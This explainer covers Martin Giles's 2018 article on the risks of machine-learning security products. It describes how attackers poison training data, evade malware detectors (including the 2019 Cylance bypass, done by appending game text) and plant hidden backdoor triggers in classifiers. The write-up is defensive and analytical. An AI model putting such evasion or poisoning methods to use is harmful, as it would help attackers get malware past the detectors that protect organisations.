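# Martin Giles's 2018 article "AI for cybersecurity is a hot new thing—and a dangerous gamble"

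## Machine learning in security products before August 2018

"AI for cybersecurity is a hot new thing—and a dangerous gamble" is an article by the journalist Martin Giles, which *MIT Technology Review* published in August 2018. Giles wrote it from Black Hat, an annual conference for security researchers, and relied mainly on two talks there, one by Raffael Marty of the security firm Forcepoint and one by a team from Microsoft. Companies were then rushing out security products built on machine learning, in which programs work out their own rules from examples. Giles reported a worry that the makers had given too little thought to how these products could fail or be attacked.

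According to the Hoover Institution, where he now works, Giles spent twenty-five years at *The Economist* and led its Silicon Valley coverage for more than five of them. He then ran research and publishing at a venture capital firm focused on business technology, according to his *MIT Technology Review* biography, before becoming the magazine's San Francisco bureau chief.

### How a malware detector learns

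Older antivirus software relies on signatures. Analysts extract a sort of fingerprint from a malicious program (malware), and the software checks customers' machines for that fingerprint. Newman (2018) explained in the *Wired* article *AI Can Help Cybersecurity—If It Can Fight Through the Hype* that an attacker can evade this check by altering the program slightly. A detector that has learned the general characteristics of malware is harder to evade.

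Makers usually build one through supervised learning, which means training a model on examples that people have already labelled. They start by collecting files and labelling each one "malware" or "clean". Klein and Peters's *Defeating Machine Learning* used 20,000 files of each kind for a demonstration at Black Hat in 2015. Commercial models are trained on far more.

Next, software turns every file into a list of measurements, called features. Hyrum Anderson, who led data science at the security firm Endgame, gave a simplified example in his 2017 Black Hat talk, *Bot vs. Bot*. It used two features, the size of a file and the number of times a certain piece of text occurs in it, so each file becomes a point on a chart. An analyst writing a rule by hand might label every small file with more than three occurrences as malware, which amounts to drawing a box in one corner of the chart. Training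 automatically searches for a better boundary than the box, and it can use many more features than anyone could plot. In his own experiment, Anderson described each Windows program with 2,350 numbers, which covered its size, the text inside it, the functions it uses from other software and the statistics of its bytes.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its answers match the labels as closely as it can get them. Anderson used boosted decision trees. Each tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions, and the algorithm adds trees one at a time to correct the remaining errors. The finished model gives each new file a score, and the product raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold chosen by the maker. In his slides, Anderson called a file that scored 0.95 malicious and one that scored 0.49 "benign, just barely", so his threshold was about 0.5.

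Choosing the threshold is as much a business decision as a technical one. Unless a model separates malicious and clean files perfectly, lowering the threshold to catch more malware also flags more clean files. On test files, Klein and Peters's model wrongly flagged 3.5% of the clean ones (false positives) and missed 3.8% of the malicious ones. Its recall, the share of all malicious files that it caught, was therefore 96.2%.

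Nearly every file at an ordinary company is clean, so a model with those figures would raise mostly false alarms there. Suppose the company scans a million files and a thousand of them are malicious. At the rates Klein and Peters measured, the model would catch 962, miss 38 and raise about 35,000 false alarms. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, would be below 3%. No vendor could sell that, so a vendor would raise the threshold for an alarm, and the model would then miss more malware.

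Some security products work without labelled data. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) described tools that monitor the behaviour of users and applications and raise an alert when it departs from the norm. These tools face much the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks, since plenty of unusual behaviour is innocent.

### Poisoning and evasion

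In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from so that the model later makes mistakes that suit the attacker. Newman's example was the spam filter, which learns partly from user reports. Attackers who control thousands of accounts can use them to mark malicious messages as "Not Spam". If the filter next trains on those labels without checking them, it will be more likely to let similar messages through.

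The other approach, evasion, changes the file and leaves the model alone. Anderson's scores of 0.95 and 0.49 were for the same piece of malware, before and after changes to its structure that did not affect what it did when it ran. A model can't measure harmful intent directly, so it relies on features that were correlated with malware in the training set, such as file sizes and text counts. Evasion works because an attacker can change many of these features. Anderson ranked it as easiest for an attacker who has a full copy of the model, harder for one who can only submit files and see the score, and hardest for one who sees only a verdict of clean or malicious.

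Tampering during training is probably the worse of the two for a defender, because it can be invisible. In their 2019 paper *Trusting Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity, a Double-Edged Sword*, Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi pointed out that a model with a hidden trigger behaves as expected until the attacker uses it. A good record before then is therefore no evidence that the model is sound.

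### Why vendors adopted the method, and how they sold it

There was still a strong case for machine learning, starting with the volume of work facing security companies and their customers. In September 2016, Eugene Kaspersky gave figures from his antivirus company in *The Artificial ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Bubble and the Future of Cybersecurity*. At the start of the century, its staff analysed about 300 malicious programs a day. By 2016 the figure was around 300,000, but the company had only four times as many analysts. He wrote that machine learning made up the difference, and that automated systems accounted for 99.9% of the attacks the company detected. Newman cited a 2016 IBM estimate that the average organisation faced more than 200,000 security events a day.

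Hiring could not solve this. Brundage and colleagues cited a 2016 survey in eight countries in which 82% of decision-makers reported a shortage of security skills. CB Insights' *Cybersecurity's Next Step* (2016) listed the demand for security staff first among the reasons companies were turning to AI. Machine learning also had a technical appeal. Phil Roth, a data scientist at Endgame, told Newman that attackers mostly reuse old code, since writing malware from scratch takes a lot of effort for an uncertain reward. A model that has learned the old techniques can therefore recognise a slightly new attack, and its makers can update it less often than a list of signatures.

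Security marketing went much further. At the RSA security conference in San Francisco in April 2018, Newman found many vendors promising impenetrable defences, with AI that could instantly spot any malware on a network and detect intrusions before they started. Marcin Kleczynski, the head of the security firm Malwarebytes, told her that most of these companies were just training machine-learning models, and that calling it AI "confuses the hell out of customers". Malwarebytes was also promoting machine-learning detection at the conference. In ABI Research's *Machine Learning in Cybersecurity to Boost Big Data, Intelligence, and Analytics Spending*, the analyst Dimitrios Pavlakis announced an "artificial intelligence security revolution" that would displace a large portion of traditional antivirus within five years.

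### The forecast and the survey

Taddeo and colleagues cited a forecast that the market for AI in cybersecurity would grow from $1 billion in 2016 to $34.8 billion by 2025. They credited it to MarketsandMarkets, a firm that sells such forecasts to businesses. The firm's own announcement, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Cybersecurity Market worth 34.81 Billion USD by 2025*, gives the same figure for 2025 but starts from $3.92 billion in 2017, with growth of about 31% a year. The trade site SecurityWorldMarket reported those numbers in January 2018 in *Healthy growth rate predicted for Artificial Intelligence in Security*. The two starting figures are hard to reconcile, because the market would have had to almost quadruple between 2016 and 2017. The $1 billion may come from a different edition or a narrower definition, and it deserves less confidence than the other figures.

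The best available figure for 2025 comes from another research firm, Gartner (2026), which in May 2026 put worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity in 2025 at $25.9 billion, about a quarter below the forecast. That is not bad for a forecast made more than seven years ahead, if the two firms were counting the same things, but they may well not have been. Gartner's announcement doesn't define the category. For 2026, Gartner expected $51.3 billion, while MarketsandMarkets' *AI Cybersecurity Market worth $95.25 billion by 2031* gives $31.25 billion, less than MarketsandMarkets had once forecast for 2025. It is safe to conclude that the market grew enormously, and that nobody knows its size to within a few billion dollars, since the two estimates for 2026 differ by about $20 billion.

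Surveys of buyers are similarly imprecise. In February 2018 Cisco (2018), which sells network equipment and security products, published a survey of 3,600 security chiefs and managers in 26 countries. Its headline figures were that 39% of organisations were reliant on automation, 34% on machine learning and 32% "highly reliant" on AI. A blog post by Cisco (2018) about the same survey gave figures of 83% for automation and 74% for AI. Cisco did not explain the difference; perhaps the lower figures count only the respondents who gave the strongest answers. On either reading, a large share of security chiefs already relied on these tools.

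Respondents told Cisco that they were eager to add machine learning and AI, but some were frustrated by the number of false positives. Organisations in the survey left 44% of their security alerts uninvestigated, so they had little capacity for false alarms. In July 2018, a few weeks before Giles's article, Honzak, the security director of a software company, discussed the headline figures in a trade press article, *Why Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Silver Bullet for Cybersecurity*. Honzak (2018) wished the optimists good luck and doubted that AI would be useful for much beyond spotting malicious behaviour.

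### Warnings from 2015 to April 2018

People in the industry had been raising more specific doubts for three years. Bob Klein and Ryan Peters worked for BluVector, a security vendor, and one slide of their 2015 talk mocked their own trade by listing the advantages of machine learning as "Unstoppable" and its disadvantages as "None". They objected to how vendors distributed their models. A vendor typically trains one model and ships it to every customer, so an attacker who gets a copy can test variants of a malicious file in private until one passes, and can then be confident that it will pass everywhere. Signatures had always had this flaw, and machine learning sold in the same way had it too.

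Klein and Peters proposed that each customer's copy of the model keep learning from that customer's own files, with an analyst correcting its mistakes. They tested this on clean local files, all of which the original model had wrongly flagged. Adding 1,000 local files to the 20,000 clean ones in the training set cut false positives on local data to 7.1% and left performance on the laboratory's test files about the same. When they retrained ten models this way, any two shared only about 46% of their mistakes, so one customer's model might well catch a file that another's had missed. They acknowledged that vendors would find the scheme costly and awkward to run. Their slides do not mention that an intruder on a customer's network could try to poison a model that learns from that network, which makes the analyst's checks the main protection.

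In 2016, Kaspersky accused start-ups of selling decades-old techniques under a new name and keeping independent testers away from their products. He predicted that the eventual disappointment would discredit machine learning, which he considered one of the most promising fields in security. The start-ups were his competitors, and his essay praises his own company's machine learning at some length. His point about testing holds whatever his motive, because a buyer who cannot test a detector must rely on the vendor's claims about its error rates.

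In 2017, Anderson and his colleagues automated evasion with a program that learned by trial and error how to disguise malware from a detector while seeing only the detector's verdicts. It succeeded with 12% of ransomware samples, and retraining the detector on the disguised files brought that down to 8%. These rates were modest, and the detector was a model made for the demonstration. But the disguises also reduced detection by commercial scanners that the program had never practised on. On average, the number that flagged a sample fell from 35 out of 62 to 25. Anderson advised vendors to attack their own models before somebody else did, and to avoid showing outsiders the models' scores.

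Anderson also co-wrote the *Malicious Use* report of February 2018 with 25 others, mostly from universities, policy institutes and AI laboratories. The report took the problem from security conferences to policymakers. *Malicious Use* noted that "relatively little attention" had gone into making AI-based defences robust against attackers who expect them, and that machine learning could therefore give attackers more to attack. Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, only experiments by researchers, although 62% of respondents in a survey of Black Hat attendees expected such attacks within twelve months.

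Two months later, Newman's report from the RSA conference brought the argument to a general readership. It described a phishing generator that researchers at the security firm Cyxtera had trained on more than 100 million past attacks, using only data and software that a criminal could also obtain. According to the firm, an average phishing attacker got past an AI-based detector 0.3% of the time, and the generator did so more than 15% of the time. Researchers urged keeping people involved in the decisions. Battista Biggio, who studies the security of machine learning at the University of Cagliari, told Newman that a system should be able to flag unfamiliar inputs and refer them to a human.

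## August 2018: what the article said and the two talks behind it

Marty spoke at Black Hat on Thursday 9 August 2018. Giles's article was out by that Sunday, when a security news digest, Cyware's *AI for cybersecurity is a hot new thing—and a dangerous gamble* (2018), linked to it. On 22 August CDSA, a trade body, reposted a one-sentence summary of the article, probably the line under its headline. According to that repost, *AI for Cybersecurity is a Hot New Thing* (2018), machine learning can help guard against cyberattacks, but hackers can foil it by targeting the data it trains on and the warning signs it looks for.

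Two days later, Griffin (2018) published a full-length reworking of the article, *Hackers use data science to evade state of the art AI cybersecurity*, on the website of his futurist advisory firm. His wording needs some caution, because he claims in the headline that hackers already evade the best systems but describes in the text only what they could do. The claims below, and their order, are Griffin's. The speakers' slides confirm several of them and contain nearly all of the technical detail.

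### The claims

Giles began with the vendors' motives. Security companies had good reasons to want automation, but Marty and other speakers thought many were launching AI products because customers who believed the hype would not consider a vendor without one. Such a company could easily overlook ways its product might fail, and its customers would then feel safer than they were.

Most of the technical warnings concerned supervised learning. A company in a hurry might train its model without first removing anomalous entries from the data, and the model would then miss some attacks. Giles also warned of data poisoning, in which an intruder in the company's systems switches labels on the training data, and of evasion, in which an attacker removes the features that trigger an alarm. Researchers already knew about both, but Giles was telling people who bought the products.

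Giles took his warning about relying on a single master algorithm from Microsoft's session. If an attacker compromises that algorithm, the company has no other signal that anything is wrong. Holly Stewart and Jugal Parikh said that Microsoft's Windows Defender service used many algorithms with different training data and features, so that a compromised algorithm's results would differ from the others'. This works only if the attacker has not compromised the others too, a condition that Griffin's version includes.

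The remaining two problems were explainability and staffing. Explainability is how far people can work out why a model gave a particular answer, and with very complex algorithms nobody may be able to explain a strange result. Few people knew both security and data science well, so few could supervise the products properly.

The speakers all thought machine learning had an important place in defence, as long as vendors and customers watched for its failures. In his slides, *AI & ML in Cybersecurity*, Marty (2018), for example, credited deep learning, which uses many-layered networks that learn their own features, with catching more malware and raising fewer false alarms than earlier machine learning. He put the number of new malware samples at 400,000 a day.

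### What algorithms assume about data

Marty presented malware detection as the success story but spent most of his talk on a harder problem, finding attackers in a record of network traffic. His slides do not mention label switching. The closest items are warnings about learning from an "infected" data set and that data can be "prone to adversarial input", so he may have described the attack aloud or in an interview.

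His main complaint was that companies used algorithms carelessly. One slide reads, "Companies are throwing algorithms on the wall to see what sticks". Free software had made algorithms easy to run for people who did not know the assumptions behind them. Many algorithms assume that the data is clean, sufficient and representative, with no extreme values. Security data often violates all of these assumptions. For example, badly configured sensors leave gaps, and users make mistakes when they report files or messages.

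An infected data set is a particular problem. If a product learns what normal traffic looks like by watching a company's network for a month while an intruder is already on it, the product will learn that the intruder's traffic is normal. Marty also warned against learning from a single customer, whose habits may be nothing like anyone else's. Klein and Peters's proposal for local learning is consistent with this warning, because each model served only the customer whose files it had learned from.

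His clearest example was the port number, which identifies the service that network traffic is for. Ordinary web pages use port 80 and encrypted ones use port 443. An attendee, bubbva (2018), in *BH18*, noted from the talk that an algorithm that treats these numbers as quantities may treat 443 as an outlier because it is far from 80. Anyone who works with networks knows that the two services are closely related. Port numbers serve as names, as do internet addresses and the codes that web servers return.

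People who lack security knowledge also miss obvious errors in the data. Marty showed a data set in which somebody had mixed up source and destination ports and one entry gave port 70000, although port numbers stop at 65535. The data scientists who worked on this data had, according to bubbva, found "attacks" at port 0, but a network engineer would have suspected the data first.

Even with clean data and a sensible measure of distance, the settings matter. Marty took traffic from two types of machine and ran it through t-SNE, a method that plots complicated data as dots on a flat chart, with similar items close together. The chart should have shown two clusters, but one choice of settings gave no clear separation, another gave three clusters, and a third gave what he called a mess. The danger in his title arises when a company lets software grant or refuse access based on a device's cluster.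 Someone locked out because of a badly chosen setting will have trouble finding out why.

Marty did not think deep learning could solve the network traffic problem, because it needs labels and nobody has labelled the traffic. A record of one machine contacting another rarely shows by itself whether anything is wrong. He concluded that supervised methods in general could not solve most security problems. He offered no count of problems to support this sweeping claim, but the contrast with malware is sound, because analysts can examine a file and say what it is.

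### Marty's alternative

In the abstract of his talk, Marty complained that companies were using "algorithms that nobody understands" instead of building security knowledge into their systems. He proposed a belief network, a diagram of linked statements, each with a probability, in which evidence for one statement changes the probabilities of the others.

Building the network starts with a question, here whether an attacker has compromised a device. An expert then lists relevant observations. Marty's example has sixteen observations, including a connection to a newly registered web domain, a sudden transfer of a huge amount of data, and a new operating system. Some have innocent explanations, so the network also records whether the machine has just had an update or is under maintenance.

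Sixteen yes-or-no observations can combine in 65,536 ways, far too many for anyone to assign a probability to each. Marty therefore sorted them into five groups, such as "suspicious host state" and "anomalous network behavior". Five groups combine in only 32 ways, few enough for an expert to answer questions about. In his example, the expert gives a 0.3 probability of compromise for a device with highly suspicious network behaviour but no match in lists of known threats.

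Bayes' theorem does the updating. One of Marty's groups concerns tunnelling, in which an attacker hides one kind of traffic inside another. A possible sign is encrypted traffic on port 23, which belongs to an old remote-login system that does not encrypt anything. With the bar read as "given", the theorem gives:

P(tunnelling | encrypted traffic) = P(encrypted traffic | tunnelling) × P(tunnelling) ÷ P(encrypted traffic)

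Marty set the probability of tunnelling and the probability of seeing such traffic at 0.01 each. If an expert adds that half of all tunnelling devices would produce such traffic, the probability that a device producing it is tunnelling is 0.5 × 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 0.5. One observation has raised the probability from 1% to 50%, and anyone can follow the calculation.

Marty thought the main advantage of such a network was that people could check and extract what it contained. He also advised against estimating the probabilities of observations from past data, because the past may not include the next attack. But each problem needs its own diagram, and he found a general one for network traffic hard to build. The numbers are also only as accurate as the expert's guesses. His slides contain no detection or false-alarm rates for the method, so he makes a better case against careless machine learning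 than for this replacement.

His less ambitious advice to companies included choosing the problem before the algorithm, making models discard facts that no longer hold, and sending cases to an expert when a model's confidence is low, much as Biggio had urged in April. He also recommended combining several algorithms, which was the main subject of Microsoft's talk.

### Microsoft's many models

In their talk, *Protecting the Protector*, Parikh, Stewart and Treit reported a real attack. Software publishers sign their programs with digital certificates, and security systems trust a certificate more if it has a good record. Somebody had been sending Microsoft synthetic traffic to build up one certificate's reputation quickly, in an attempt to corrupt the data the models learned from. The attack apparently took place in early 2016, since the chart of it includes a 29 February.

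The team noticed the attack because an unusually large share of traffic from Windows 8 computers was going unclassified. The attackers had guessed some of the main features the models relied on, including the certificate. The team built additional models that used other features to recognise the fake traffic and remove it from the training data. It also began checking incoming data for anomalies before training on it.

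Microsoft's defence also depended on where the models ran. A model on the customer's own computer works without an internet connection, but attackers can test it in private, as Klein and Peters had warned. Parikh and colleagues kept many of their models on Microsoft's servers, where the company can see such testing. The service handled about 2.3 billion queries a day.

An ensemble combines the verdicts of several models into one. It helps little if the models all make the same mistakes, so the team varied them in four ways:

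- **Features.** One model looked at the structure of a file, another at its behaviour, and another at what happened when the team ran it in isolation.
- **Training algorithms.** The team used several kinds of decision tree, simpler linear models and deep networks.
- **Training data.** Some models learned to recognise malware and others to recognise clean files, and some specialised in one type of file or in business customers.
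- **Optimisation settings.** The team also varied the settings that control how a model learns.

The number of features ranged from about 500 in the smallest model to more than 16 million in the largest.

A further model, the combining layer, takes the outputs of all the others and learns how much weight to give each one. The simpler version uses only yes-or-no verdicts, while the other uses probabilities. The team described a small attack on targets in central and western Canada that shows the benefit. Three models scored a file between 0.06 and 0.08, which suggested it was clean, and a model built on researchers' expertise scored it 0.99. The average of the four is 0.30, which would probably have let the file through. Microsoft ran several combining models, which gave scores of 0.27, 0.84 and 0.91, and the highest score led to a verdict of malware. Speed mattered because the attack reached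 most of its targets within five and a half hours.

An example from Parikh and colleagues casts doubt on one of the advantages they listed for an ensemble, easy interpretation. Many of the models returned no result for the file in the example, and the only two shown with a score rated it clean, at 0.01 and 0.07. The ensemble scored it 0.92 and classified it as malware. The combining layer also takes into account which models returned no result, and that pattern may have been decisive, but an analyst could not tell from the scores. Marty's explainability problem therefore also applies to the layer that combines the models.

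To test whether a few bad models could make the ensemble much less accurate, the team added up to ten models that answered at random. With none, the ensemble caught 96.18% of malware and wrongly flagged 0.87% of clean files. With ten, it caught 95.85% and wrongly flagged 0.91%. The team called the drop in detection negligible.

The test is fairly gentle, because the combining layer can learn during training that a random model is worthless and ignore it. A clever attacker would corrupt a model that the layer had learned to rely on. The team came closer to testing this when it disturbed the output of one working model, and it reported that the ensemble held up at a false-positive rate of 1%. That result supports what Giles reported about a single compromised algorithm, but it doesn't show what happens when an attacker fools several models at once, which is a real possibility if they share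 features.

### A detector with 98% accuracy that missed nine attacks in ten

In their talk, Parikh and colleagues recommended a time-split test, which means training a model on older files and testing it on newer ones. This is closer to real use than a random split, because malware changes and a deployed detector always faces files newer than its training data.

On one such test, the model caught 2,177 malicious files and missed 21,182. It raised 14,004 false alarms and correctly passed 2,097,228 clean files. Its accuracy, the share of all files it judged correctly, was therefore 98.35%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure even though the model missed most of the malicious files.

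But only about 1% of the files were malicious. A program that called every file clean would have been 98.9% accurate, beating the model without catching anything. Recall and precision are much more informative. The model caught 2,177 of the 23,359 malicious files, a recall of 9.3%. It raised 16,181 alarms, of which 2,177 were correct, a precision of 13.5%, so roughly six alarms in seven were false. A customer who bought this detector for its accuracy would have the false sense of security that Giles described.

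The team then ran the model for an hour on live data, where it did far better, with 92% recall and 97% precision. Some of the improvement came from information about the correct answers that had leaked into the features. This could happen if, say, one feature recorded another product's verdict on a file and the label came partly from the same verdict. The model would then be copying the answer, and would do worse on a new file that no other product had checked. After the team filtered out the leaks it knew about, recall on the same data fell to 82%.

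| | Time-split test | Live data, with leaks | Live data, known leaks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files caught | 2,177 | 703,140 | 625,324 |
| Malicious files missed | 21,182 | 59,131 | 136,947 |
| False alarms | 14,004 | 21,030 | 29,540 |
| Clean files passed | 2,097,228 | 8,013,623 | 8,005,113 |
| Recall | 9.3% | 92.2% | 82.0% |
| Precision | 13.5% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy | 98.35% | 99.1% | 98.1% |

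The table's accuracies for live data are calculated from the counts and are slightly higher than those printed on the slides. In both sets of figures, accuracy barely changed while the number of missed files more than doubled.

Parikh and colleagues did not explain why recall was 9% on one test and 82% on the other. Perhaps the live figures count a common piece of malware every time a computer meets it, so a few easy cases make up most of the total. A buyer who hears a single detection rate needs to ask which files the vendor tested and whether they were newer than the training data.

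### How far to trust the sources

Every expert named in Griffin's version worked for a vendor. Marty was vice president of corporate strategy at Forcepoint and had earlier worked at several other security and data companies. Stewart and Parikh worked on the product whose design they recommended. Warnings about rivals who rely on one algorithm serve the interests of a company that sells many. Griffin's version includes no customer, independent tester or academic who might have disagreed.

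Still, both talks include admissions that a marketing department would have left out. Marty announced his talk in Security Boulevard's *AI & ML in Cybersecurity* (2018), where he blamed "vendors and practitioners alike", which includes his own employer. Microsoft's team disclosed an attack on its training data and a test with 9.3% recall. These admissions make the speakers more credible about the weaknesses of machine learning than about the remedies they preferred. No evidence was given for belief networks, and the evidence for the other remedies came entirely from the speakers themselves.

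The larger gap is in the article's examples. It names no product that had failed, and it leaves out the fake certificate traffic, which was the best evidence in either talk that attackers were already trying this. Readers had to take the speakers' word for the danger. A well-known case came only a year later, when researchers bypassed a detector made by the security firm Cylance.

Griffin's version also leaves out attackers' use of AI, which Brundage et al. and Newman had both covered earlier that year. The omission was defensible, since the known examples were still researchers' experiments and the article was about the weakness of defenders' tools.

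## 2018 to 2023: reception and the first tests of the warnings

Giles's article drew little response. Cyware linked to it, CDSA reposted its summary and Griffin rewrote it. In *AI and intelligence* (2018), Griffin also wrote that hackers "have found a way to create malware that can't be detected", a claim that neither Black Hat talk supports.

The longest commentary was *Is Cybersecurity Ready for AI and Machine Learning?* by the app developer Dogtown Media. It repeated the main warnings and quoted Marty, who had called the situation "a little concerning, and in some cases even dangerous". Dogtown Media concluded that it did not seem a great time to combine AI and cybersecurity. Marty had not gone nearly that far, since he thought machine learning had made real progress against malware. Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal of Giles's article, and no scholarly paper seems to cite it.

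Many people in the industry already agreed, which is probably one reason for the lack of argument. WeLiveSecurity, the news site of the antivirus company ESET, reached a similar verdict at the same conference. Vendors had mostly claimed that machine learning would fix security for good, and it hadn't. The site argued that to software, an internet address has no meaning and is only a few numbers near each other. Marty had made almost exactly the same point about ports. ESET's writer also expected scammers to use free AI software to produce more variants of malware and more convincing phishing emails. Dark Reading's *Artificial Malevolence* likewise reported talk at Black Hat that attackers were catching up.

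Giles's article left out attackers' use of AI, but he took it up in January 2019 in a second piece for *MIT Technology Review*, *Five Emerging Cyber-Threats To Worry About In 2019*. One of the five threats was the poisoning of AI defences, which he again illustrated with label switching. He added that attackers could use generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks that train against each other, to guess which algorithms a defender was using. Nate Fick, the chief executive of Endgame, told him that AI could help to separate signals from noise but would also generate the most sophisticated attacks "in the hands of the wrong people". Anderson had built an automated attacker at Fick's company two years earlier.

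Giles also warned of fake video and audio, which criminals could use to back up the instructions in a phishing email. He again gave no example of a security product that had failed, but an example appeared six months later.

### The Cylance bypass

Cylance, a subsidiary of BlackBerry, sold antivirus software built around a neural network. It advertised that AI could predict attacks "weeks, months, or even years" ahead, according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019). On 18 July 2019, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, announced that they could get most malware past the product by adding harmless text to each file, without changing what the malware did when it ran.

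The two had studied the product's logs, code and patents, and found that it strongly favoured a popular video game. Cylance had apparently made an exception for the game because the product kept blocking it. Adding text copied from the game to a malicious file therefore made the file look safe. The product scored files from -1000 (most malicious) to +1000. In one test, the added text moved a version of Mimikatz, a well-known hacking tool, from -852 to +999, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*. In SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, Ashkenazy said the project took about a week.

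Accounts of the success rate differ. Skylight reported that the bypass worked on all ten leading malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Security Affairs' *BlackBerry Cylance addresses AI-based antivirus engine bypass* gave over 83% for the same 384 files, and Loeb gave 84%. The CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that tracks software flaws, put the figure at about 85% in its public notice *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). These numbers differ by only about 25 files, perhaps because people counted borderline scores differently.

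Cylance's internal tests found that 50% of malicious programs got through. The CERT Coordination Center thought the disagreement over the rate mattered little, because an attacker would need little effort at either rate. Even at 50%, an attacker with four unrelated malicious programs would have about a 94% chance of getting at least one through.

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) objected to the researchers' term "universal bypass". It said the technique defeated one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. By 21 July the company had corrected the scoring on its servers and promised new software for customers' machines within days. It had added checks for tampering, adjusted the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

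Skylight had published without warning Cylance first, which Loeb called "completely irresponsible". Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini did not regard the problem as a software vulnerability. That is a weak defence, since customers were exposed for at least three days whatever the problem is called. None of these accounts mentions a criminal using the technique. The case is stronger evidence than a laboratory experiment because the product was on sale, but it is not evidence of an attack in the field.

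### A general weakness, and what it meant for ensembles

The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop Skylight's particular text and make similar tricks harder to find, but not to solve the problem. It judged that Cylance's model had relied too heavily on specific details of a file, a common weakness of machine learning, and that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". Skylight's method of finding the weak features would probably work on other vendors' products too.

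This was an inference from other fields, such as face recognition, in which researchers had fooled neural networks. The notice acknowledged a lack of public evidence on whether the structure of computer files makes tampering harder. Anderson's 2017 experiment is some evidence that the structure does not prevent tampering. Skylight succeeded far more often than Anderson had, probably because Ashkenazy and Zini had reverse-engineered the product, while his program received only verdicts.

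According to the notice, Cylance already used an ensemble, the remedy in Giles's article. Musser and Garriott (2021), in *Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, explained how Cylance's models seem to have fitted together. The main model detected malware reasonably well but blocked some legitimate games, so Cylance added a second model that measured how closely a file resembled a list of approved games. A high enough score let the file through even if the main model had flagged it, which meant Skylight only had to fool the second model.

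Suppose an attacker has an even chance of fooling each of two models, independently. The attacker succeeds a quarter of the time if both models must clear a file before it can run, but three-quarters of the time if either can clear it, which is worse than using one model. Microsoft's ensemble was closer to the safer rule in the Canadian attack, where a detection by one combining model was enough to classify the file as malicious. That rule produces more false alarms, which Cylance was apparently trying to reduce. The advice to use several models is therefore incomplete without a rule for what happens when they disagree.

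Musser and Garriott blamed the added model and thought the main one had probably not been vulnerable to this trick. The CERT Coordination Center blamed machine learning more generally. Both explanations can be right. The exception for games made the trick so easy, but removing it would not have made the product safe because of the general weakness of machine learning.

Skylight and the CERT Coordination Center also agreed that the remedy was to keep older methods such as signatures alongside machine learning. Ashkenazy and Zini admitted that vendors would then lose one of the attractions of machine learning, since they would have to maintain several detection systems and update them often. They thought products from Symantec and Trend Micro, which relied less on AI, were not at risk in the same way. They suspected that Endgame's product might be vulnerable, but did not test it. AVID (2023),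 a public database of AI failures, later listed the Cylance case as an adversarial example, meaning an input altered to fool a model.

### Careless training data

Outsiders can buy a finished product and attack it, but they rarely see its training data. Researchers therefore tested the warnings about training data on published methods and public data sets.

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, listed ten common mistakes and looked for them in 30 papers published over the previous decade at the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper, a third helped to settle disputes, and the papers' authors got the benefit of the doubt. Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes. In 90% of them, the data at least partly failed to represent the real problem. In 73%, the model used information it would not have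 in practice, much like the leaks that Microsoft's team had found in its own features. The reviewers also surveyed the papers' authors, and all 49 who replied agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one of the mistakes.

To measure the damage, Arp and colleagues tested two published detectors of Android malware. Data sets for this task tend to combine clean apps from Google Play with malicious ones from Chinese app stores. The team trained both detectors on such a mix of 10,000 clean apps and 1,000 malicious ones, then repeated the experiment with malicious apps that also came from Google Play.

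| Detector and measure | Malware from Chinese stores | Malware from Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| DREBIN, recall | 96.4% | 84.6% |
| OPSEQS, accuracy | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| OPSEQS, recall | 88.3% | 73.4% |

Again, most of the problem did not show up in the accuracy figures. One of the five strongest signs of a clean app was the web address of Google Play, so a detector had partly learned to tell which app store an app came from. Two members of the team, Arp and Rieck, had helped create DREBIN, so the criticism applied to their own work too.

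The result was more embarrassing for network traffic, which Marty considered the harder problem. KITSUNE, a detector made of 13 small neural networks, computes 115 features for every packet of data. The team ran it on a recording of malware spreading among household devices. At a false-alarm rate of one harmless packet in a thousand, KITSUNE caught 88.2% of the malicious packets. A simple rule that counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6%. The rule would probably fail against a quieter attack, but the recording was evidently too easy a test to show whether the neural networks were worth having.

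These were academic methods, and a large vendor has far more data than a university. But the 30 papers had passed expert review at the best conferences, while vendors' tests usually get no outside review, so vendors probably made some of the same mistakes.

### Poisoned training data

In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (2020), Severi, Meyer and colleagues at Northeastern University and the security firm FireEye tested deliberate corruption of training data. They ruled out label switching, the method Giles had described in both articles. Security companies get many of their training files from services to which anyone can upload. These services label each file by running a collection of antivirus programs on it, and an attacker cannot control the results. Switching labels would require breaking into the service or the security company.

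An attacker can still choose what to upload. In the scheme Severi and colleagues tested, the attacker adds a hidden pattern to harmless files, which the antivirus programs correctly label as clean. A model that trains on enough of these files learns to treat the pattern as a sign of a clean file. The attacker can later put the same pattern into malware.

The team used a public training set of 600,000 Windows files, half of them malicious, and poisoned 1% of it, or 6,000 files. In the most effective version, which used a pattern of eight features out of 2,351, a model based on decision trees caught less than 3% of the malware carrying the pattern. Before the poisoning, it had caught all of those programs. Its accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1% on average, so routine testing would not have revealed the damage.

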